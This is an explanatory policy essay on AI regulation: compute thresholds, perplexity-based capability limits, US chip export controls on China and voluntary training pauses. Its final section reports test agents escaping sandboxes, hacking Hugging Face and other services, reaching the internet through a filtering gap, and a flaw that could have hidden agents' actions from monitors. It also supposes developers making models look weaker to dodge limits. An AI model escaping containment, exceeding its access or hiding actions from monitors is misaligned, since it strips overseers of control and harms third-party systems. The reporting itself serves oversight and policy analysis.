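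DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is an example of what worried her. It uses 37 billion of its adjustable numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives a rough estimate of its training compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the European threshold. Yet R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, performed close to the best model OpenAI had released at the time.

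Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, but they say a threshold should work as an initial filter. It picks out models for evaluation, and the evaluations determine which safeguards those models need. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call a threshold a trigger for further scrutiny and want a mechanism for updating it. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent. A model's tested capabilities or its number of users would be a better measure, but training compute can be known before the model exists and these can't. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also help check the compute figure.

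This is a good answer for a large model that turns out to be harmless, because its developer loses some time and money on an evaluation and the regulator can then drop any precautions. It is much less convincing for a small model that turns out to be dangerous, because the filter never triggers the evaluation that would reveal the danger. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if somebody notices them. Hooker's criticism therefore applies to anyone who treats a model below the threshold as safe, but it doesn't show that governments would do better without a filter. They would then have to evaluate every model, choose among them by some vaguer standard, or wait until after release.

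A filter's usefulness also depends on which compute is counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, since the fine-tuning that followed usually took about 1% as much. That was reasonable in 2024, but reinforcement learning now uses far more. If a developer used 7 × 10^24 operations on the main run and as many again on later training, the model would fall below the 10^25 threshold by their count. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest adding up all the training before release, which would put the model at 1.4 × 10^25.

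### Why the law doesn't use effective compute

An obvious fix is to adjust compute for progress in algorithms. Effective compute is the number of operations used, multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's algorithms relative to a reference method. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 operations two years after the reference date counts as 9 × 10^25. A threshold in effective compute would stay at roughly the same level of capability without anyone having to lower it.

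Heim and Koessler accept that adjusting compute for algorithmic progress would track risk better, but consider the adjusted figure much harder to measure. Published estimates of that progress differ widely. At a gain of 2x a year, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 4 × 10^25 after two years, and at 60x it counts as 3.6 × 10^28. A legislature that wrote one of these rates into law would be deciding a disputed scientific question, and a company just above the threshold would have a strong reason to challenge the choice in court.

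Even a correct average would be wrong for most developers, since efficiency varies widely, including within a single company. To correct each model separately, a regulator would need to know the developer's secret methods and compare them with the reference method on an agreed test. The result would depend on the test and perhaps on the size of the models compared. Much of this work could start only once training was under way.

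Effective compute is easier to use in a company's own policy than in a law. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The company knew its own methods and did not need anyone else to agree on the conversion. For a law, a plain compute threshold that is regularly reviewed is cruder but probably more workable, provided the reviews actually happen.

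### The filter under each ceiling

If the ceiling on capability is high, a threshold that rises with the largest training runs can keep covering the frontier models. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no surge like the one expected above a fixed threshold. Such a rule is also fairly predictable for companies. A rival's larger run can only raise the threshold, so a model planned to fall safely below it will stay below it. The regulator needs to know the size of the largest run, but the companies doing such runs would already have to report it.

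A rising compute threshold does not cover developers who trail the frontier, so a government worried about them would have to keep a second, lower threshold, perhaps with lighter duties.

If AI capability has a low ceiling, it is harder to say what a compute threshold selects. Suppose the first model to reach the ceiling takes 10^27 operations. If efficiency improves 6x a year, then 2.6 years later an efficient newcomer can build a model as good as anybody's with fewer than 10^25 operations, and so without notifying the Commission. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more ordinary companies exceed 10^25 operations with models no better than those the regulator has already seen. With 300 models on the list, at the hypothetical cost of $2 million each, compliance would cost $600 million in total, and the authorities would learn less and less from it.

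That sum is small compared with what the industry spends, and a sensible regulator could reduce it. If a model is no more capable than one experts have already examined, its developer could skip most of the capability tests and show only that its safeguards work. Under a low ceiling, the loss of protection is greater than this expense. If the ceiling is above the danger level, nearly all the models at the plateau are dangerous, and the threshold separates them by how much compute their developers wasted in training.

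Anthropic has proposed a different way to keep the burden off small companies. The Decoder reports that the framework would cover only developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review these criteria at least yearly and eventually replace the compute threshold with a capability threshold. The revenue and spending conditions work well while only rich companies can build the most dangerous systems, but after a plateau they would exempt the followers who are catching up.

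### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

Limits based on what a model can do would avoid the problem of efficiency. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argued that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its builders had aligned it perfectly. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

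For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safeguards to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants to measure capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

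Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Take a text that begins "The program opened the" and continues "file and read it". If a model gives those four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 as it reaches them, its log-perplexity is the average of their negative logarithms:

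−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4)/4 = 0.80

Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely words each time. A better model might assign the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, for a log-perplexity of 0.66. Log-perplexity is the same kind of prediction error as the L in the scaling law that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used. A limit on log-perplexity therefore applies to the result of training, however few operations the developer needed.

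OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model scoring about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50% for the correct token. The steps look small for such large differences in ability, and nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which step.

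### Weaknesses of perplexity

Pachocki himself names several problems. The first is that companies are hard to compare, because they train on different data, test on different texts and split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a total probability of 1/16, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four. The first has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and the second 0.69, though they predict the word equally well. Measured in bits per letter, both score 0.33, which is 4 bits divided by 12 letters. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure of this kind for comparing companies. Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as reporting 0.819 for a Microsoft model, but this figure was directly comparable only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and split words the same way.

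Perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after the main training run. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed most of the progress of those years. Developers facing such a limit today would presumably move their chips and researchers to reinforcement learning.

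Predicting text also doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. For example, a model that assigns a 51% probability to the right answer on each of two yes-or-no questions gets both right and has a log-perplexity of 0.67. Another that assigns 99% and 49% gets one wrong, but has a lower log-perplexity of 0.36. Effects like this may largely cancel out over billions of tokens, but a small difference between two companies' scores is still a poor reason to stop one of them.

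Pachocki's last caveat is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor, which is the E in the scaling law. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.50, the avoidable error has fallen by 27%, from 0.26 to 0.19. If the floor is 0.65, it has fallen by 64%, from 0.11 to 0.04. The same improvement in score could therefore be modest or very large. Perplexity would also level off near the floor while abilities kept growing, so a government that treated it as a measure of capability might think AI had reached its limit just as small gains were becoming most important.

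Companies normally want their models to score well, but a limit would also give one that wanted to keep training a reason to make its model look worse, for instance by submitting an earlier version. An outside evaluator would need access to the real model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he didn't set a first limit or a date. OpenAI's later statement doesn't specify a number or who would enforce the limit.

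Dario Amodei is more definite about enforcement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A capability threshold backed by that power could stop a training run, which none of the compute thresholds in the table does.

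### A limit that might never bind

Under a low ceiling, where AI can never become much smarter than people, a capability limit set somewhat above human level could do very little harm, because no developer would ever reach it. The world would still pay for evaluators and secure access to models, and companies would reveal some information to competitors. The worked example includes a similar option, which lost only 0.5 under a low ceiling, compared with 4 for pausing at once.

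A limit set in perplexity might be more burdensome. Models could keep getting better at predicting text after their useful abilities had levelled off, and so reach the limit without becoming more dangerous. Developers would then have to stop until they reached a monitoring milestone, which might take years. The loss would be small if further training brought no new abilities, but the pause could still block cheaper or more reliable versions of existing ones. Requiring evidence of a dangerous ability as well as low perplexity would avoid most of this loss.

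A limit on systems far beyond human intelligence does not cover systems that are dangerous without being much smarter than people. GPT-6 Astra already finds and exploits unknown flaws in browsers, and the limit would let any number of companies build equally capable systems. Tests of specific abilities are more useful against this danger than a general measure of intelligence, and the authorities can at least use a compute threshold to identify which large developers to test.

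If the ceiling is high, the limit could be very valuable, because it would apply where further progress is most dangerous and would stay effective as algorithms improved. But it would have to stay in place while companies with a lot to gain argued for raising it, and OpenAI's version is meant to rise. It would also have to cover large groups of models, because thousands of copies working together have the same perplexity as one.

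## Controls on chip exports since 2022

Compute thresholds mostly require companies to report on their own models, while export controls are meant to keep a rival from getting the chips. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. After four years, there is plenty of evidence of their effects, though much of it fits more than one explanation.

### From the first ban to late 2026

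The first rules covered the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. They defined a powerful chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed a chip for Chinese customers, the H800, that calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly. The US government barred the H800 too in October 2023. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

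In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes how the rule limited each country in a middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, so that fewer advanced chips would reach China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

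President Trump also loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and those that passed through the United States faced a 25% tariff. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

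Few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the US approved for sale to China seem to have reached buyers there. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China in November without explaining why.

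On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted rented computing too. Until then a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned chips if the chips were in a data centre abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a model like Grok 4, but DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million H800 hours, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion.

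Congress may go further. In early December its leaders approved attaching three bills to the annual defence act, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would require the government to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan and then apply American restrictions to their companies. None of the three was law yet. Trump also opposes selling Blackwells to China for now, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he has suggested allowing it in two or three years, once better chips exist.

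### A large gap in compute and a short lag in models

Estimates of China's compute depend on what they include. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the five biggest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

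The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, including smuggled and rented chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have access to about 16%, though the two counts may differ in date and method.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative journalism point to nearly 300,000 of these, so the low end assumes that almost no smuggling went unnoticed. An earlier working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, released by the think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers brought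 in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Huawei, China's main domestic AI chipmaker, has on paper overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, but mostly because Nvidia's legal sales collapsed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. By then Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get about 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, for about 99 times as much compute in total. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply, it would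 reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Given these gaps, Chinese models are surprisingly close to the frontier. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates their lag at about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on cyber tasks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates partly describe the same models.

A lag of four months is surprisingly short. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, a hundredfold advantage in compute was worth about 1.4 years, so by a rough calculation a tenfold disadvantage should put a developer about eight months behind. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the lag from a tenfold disadvantage at one to two years. On Ho and Denain's scale, a four-month lag corresponds to having about a third of the leader's compute.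 Either Chinese companies devote a much larger share of their compute to training their best models, or much of their progress comes from something other than chips.

### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing today's China with a China that had been free to buy any chip since 2022. Neither the shares of compute nor the lag can replace that comparison.

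China's small share of AI compute is partly a result of American spending. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without export controls, though their revenue may also be low because they lack chips to serve customers. In 2026, the Chinese government also turned away 880,000 chips that the US government had approved. Those chips would have added roughly three-quarters as much compute as China had acquired through legal purchases and domestic production by the end of 2025.

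The short lag doesn't show that the controls failed, either, because without them the best Chinese models might be level with the American ones or ahead. Chinese developers can also shorten the lag in ways that chip controls barely affect. They can train on the outputs of American models, use methods that American researchers publish, and use smuggled, rented or Chinese chips. They may even have the American models themselves. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. The lag between public models is also shorter than the real one if American companies keep their best systems to themselves for months.

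Smuggling is better evidence that the controls had some effect, because buyers wouldn't pay middlemen and risk losing their supply if Chinese chips were as good. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia's banned B200s on sale there, although Nvidia told the newspaper it had no evidence of diversion. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the preference for Western chips partly to software. The programs that developers need for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, so companies prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. The controls therefore probably raised the price of compute in China and reduced the amount available, but it is not known how many months that added to the lag.

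### Two readings of DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public model. Its base model, V3, had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, or had even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* later made a version of this argument, connecting the change in China's access to chips with more efficient training, cheaper inference and the boom in open-weight models. On this view, the centre of AI development could end up in China.

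Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed, arguing in an essay and then in an interview with ChinaTalk that export controls had become more important. He estimated that costs fall fourfold each year, and said DeepSeek's model cost roughly what he would expect at that rate for one trained six months to a year after the American models it resembled. These savings don't lower total spending, he argued, because companies spend them on training better models. He expected several companies to produce models of R1's quality cheaply while the leaders, perhaps including DeepSeek, spent far more on the next generation. Whether DeepSeek could keep up would then depend on how many chips it could get. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has a stake in the conclusion.

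The compute figures support Amodei on the trend. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, and V3, which came out 21 months later, took about a sixth as many. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 6.8 over 21 months, or 11 at Amodei's rate. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, so the efficiency gain was more than sixfold, but it may not have exceeded the trend.

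V3 is also a poor test of what a company can do without good chips. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its engineers had to work around the slow connections between those chips, and Amodei credits them with important innovations, so scarcity may well have made them more inventive. But DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence that either DeepSeek or Kimi K2, another Chinese model, gave China an advantage in efficiency.

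Events since then have supported the scarcity argument more than Amodei might have expected. Nearly two years on, Chinese developers are still only months behind. According to Hugging Face, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

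Still, no Chinese company has taken the lead in the same two years, and the demand for smuggled and rented American chips suggests that Chinese developers don't think clever engineering can replace them. Amodei seems to be right that compute matters a great deal for being first, but it matters much less for following a few months behind. A government that wants to keep a capability from a rival for years needs more than an advantage in chips.

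### A lead under a high ceiling

Amodei argues that a lead over China could give the United States time to be cautious. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making sure its own systems are safe and still stay ahead, but that neither country could slow down if they were level.

If American companies had a four-month lead and paused for six months, Chinese developers who kept going at the same speed would end up two months ahead. They might slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying American companies, and there would be nothing new to copy during the pause. But the American companies also compete with each other. Export controls don't slow OpenAI relative to Anthropic or Google, so a company that stops to check its work falls behind its American rivals first. Amodei's answer is that one law can bind all of them, so a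 lead over China gives them time for safety only if such a law exists.

The gap in chips could matter more once AI systems do most AI research. A country with several times as many chips could then run several times as many automated researchers, and today's lead of a few months might grow. If the first country to build superintelligence gets a lasting advantage, as in Tan's model, a lead of a few months could be enough to secure it. The lead would matter much less if the other country could steal the finished AI model, though it would still need chips to run what it stole.

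A lead can also keep both sides racing. In the invented race between two states, a state that joined against a racing rival gave up 10 for a half chance at a prize worth 80, after allowing for the risk of ruin. It would still gain by joining with any chance of winning above one in eight, so a follower drops out only if it is far behind. A follower that trails by four months and has closed gaps before will probably put its chances well above one in eight and keep racing. The leader, knowing this, has to keep racing as well.

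What China's leaders believe about superintelligence also matters. Astral Codex Ten argues that they don't really expect it, since otherwise they wouldn't be so calm about being one or two years behind. If that's right, they may be competing over robots, factories and drones instead. An American campaign to deny them chips on the grounds that superintelligence is near could help convince them of it.

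Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve the American bargaining position if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty with China. A side that is short of chips has more to gain from a deal that limits both sides. But the controls help in bargaining only if the United States is willing to relax them in exchange, and politicians who value them as a way of winning may not be willing to do that.

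### A lead under a low ceiling

If capabilities level off near human ability, the leader has the world's best systems to itself for about four months before the follower has them too. The chips already in China would be enough for this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States. If those chips performed as well in practice as on paper, the data centre could supply the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4 in a little over four months. Better algorithms shorten that time every year through the access effect.

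The advantage would then go to whoever uses AI most widely. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy that suits this case well. China accepts somewhat weaker models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry, and meanwhile tries to get ahead by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. It already leads in much of advanced manufacturing. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise describes a broad contest between two economic systems, in which low-cost models and engineering talent matter as well as having the best model.

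Chips still matter even if AI capabilities plateau, because every robot, office assistant and drone needs inference. If both countries have equally good models but one has seven times as much compute, it can run far more copies of them. Export controls might therefore keep more of their economic and military value than the disappearing lead in model quality suggests. Their effect would weaken as inference becomes more efficient and as China makes more of its own chips, which are easier to use for running models than for training them.

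How much good the controls do depends on how dangerous AI is at the plateau. If it is harmless, the controls mainly leave Chinese hospitals and businesses with less of a useful technology, which may serve American power but prevents no catastrophe. If it is dangerous, a shortage of chips helps somewhat by limiting how many automated attacks a hostile state can run at once. But the shortage doesn't stop that state from building a dangerous model, and it does very little to hinder a small group anywhere that downloads an open-weight one. A developer short of chips may even have more reason to publish its models, since users can then run them on their own hardware.

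### What the controls cost

The most visible cost is lost sales. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In the quarter before it stopped shipping the H200 and related chips, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them to China. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on rented computing could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, but The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected no effect. Customers were waiting for more chips than Nvidia could make, so it would sell any chips it couldn't sell to one customer to someone else. The Dutch company ASML is less protected, since it expects China to account for about 20% of its revenue this year and the Match Act targets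 those sales.

Nvidia can absorb the loss of Chinese sales while the AI boom keeps other buyers queuing for its chips. If AI stopped improving and investors lost interest, that queue would disappear, and losing the Chinese market would hurt much more. Lost sales are therefore one of the few costs of the controls that are likely to be larger if the ceiling on AI capabilities is low than if it is high.

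The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Todd Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against the three bills, cites the 572,000 AI accelerators that Huawei made in the first half of 2026. It compares the chip controls to earlier American restrictions on satellites, which he says helped foreign competitors. But Huawei's output is still a few per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it would pursue self-sufficiency even if Washington sold it more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China more chips is the greater worry, because three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The controls probably speed up an effort that China would have made anyway, though it is hard to say by how much.

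The controls have also strained relations with China. In December 2024, China retaliated against chip restrictions by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, which is used in semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027 but threatened countermeasures over the November rule. This tension also weakens the controls. Agents wanted to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

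The two governments are still talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Two months later, at a summit in Shenzhen held days after the new chip rule, they promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But a joint pause would require far more trust than a safety channel, because each side would have to let the other inspect its data centres. Chinese officials who see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back may suspect that a pause has the same purpose.

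If AI levels off below the danger level, the controls still lead to lost sales, a rival chip industry and trade retaliation. The damage they do to a future pause would not matter in that case, because there would be nothing to pause for, and it matters most if the ceiling is high. A rival industry permanently weakens the controls under either ceiling. Once China can make enough good chips, the United States can no longer deny it chips or offer them in a negotiation, and that may happen before anybody knows how far AI can go.

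## Pauses by AI companies and the risk of a jump afterwards

Unlike export controls, which slow a rival, a pause slows the company that adopts it. The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, that governments step in if the companies refused, and that developers use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused in response, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

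Anthropic's Dario Amodei wasn't convinced at the time either. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), he thought the models of 2023 were too limited for serious study of deception, autonomous hacking or loss of control. By 2026 he had changed his mind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some of their training.

### OpenAI's two halts

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI shut down the service that training runs depended on, then restored it with tight restrictions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical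 capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI placed more restrictions on Astra after early evidence that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models over such concerns before. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run didn't resume until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

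Much of the work continued, though. Most of the reinforcement-learning compute that Astra-class models used between 20 July and 6 August went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. In the week after 7 August, under the new restrictions, OpenAI reports that the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the other models already had nearly three times as much compute as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

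OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but doesn't give a sum. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

The second halt began after an agent in a training run got onto the internet on 20 September. The agent should have had only an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain-name filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run permanently. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all inference in which they used tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports. ChatGPT and the public API worked normally throughout, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

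The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this halt ended on 1 October, when training resumed without internet access, though OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which counts from the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the wider halt on 25 September, so that part may have lasted only six days.

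OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI later said the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

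The September incident is also evidence about the first pause. In August OpenAI had described new network controls designed so that a single compromise would not let a model reach the internet. A month later, a model reached it through one gap in a filter. But detection had improved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the agents struck between 11 and 13 July, and the company did not trace the attack to them until 20 July. In September its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

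### Anthropic's halts and its delay

Anthropic had similar trouble over the summer. Its models had reached real servers on the internet during outside security evaluations because someone had misconfigured the network isolation. Qianlong reports that the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing some of its reinforcement-learning environments and pausing non-essential training. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that the pause in its riskier environments lasted several weeks. It doesn't seem to have published an estimate of the cost.

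Anthropic's next delay didn't follow an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining (the main training run) for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and to protect the model's weights, the adjustable numbers a thief would need to copy. He will extend the delay if Anthropic hasn't made enough progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

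Smaller research projects are continuing. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

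Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over major Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months. If that lead is four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the delay uses up about a third of it.

### How far the evidence goes

These cases show that a company can stop part of its training for days or weeks, keep serving customers and use the time productively. The pauses were too short for anyone to tell from test scores whether they slowed AI progress. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress amounts to about half a point in two weeks and 1.6 points in six weeks, well within the normal variation in scores.

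It is harder to say whether the pauses made a catastrophe less likely. The companies repaired flaws, but nobody knows how many remain. They also decided for themselves when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

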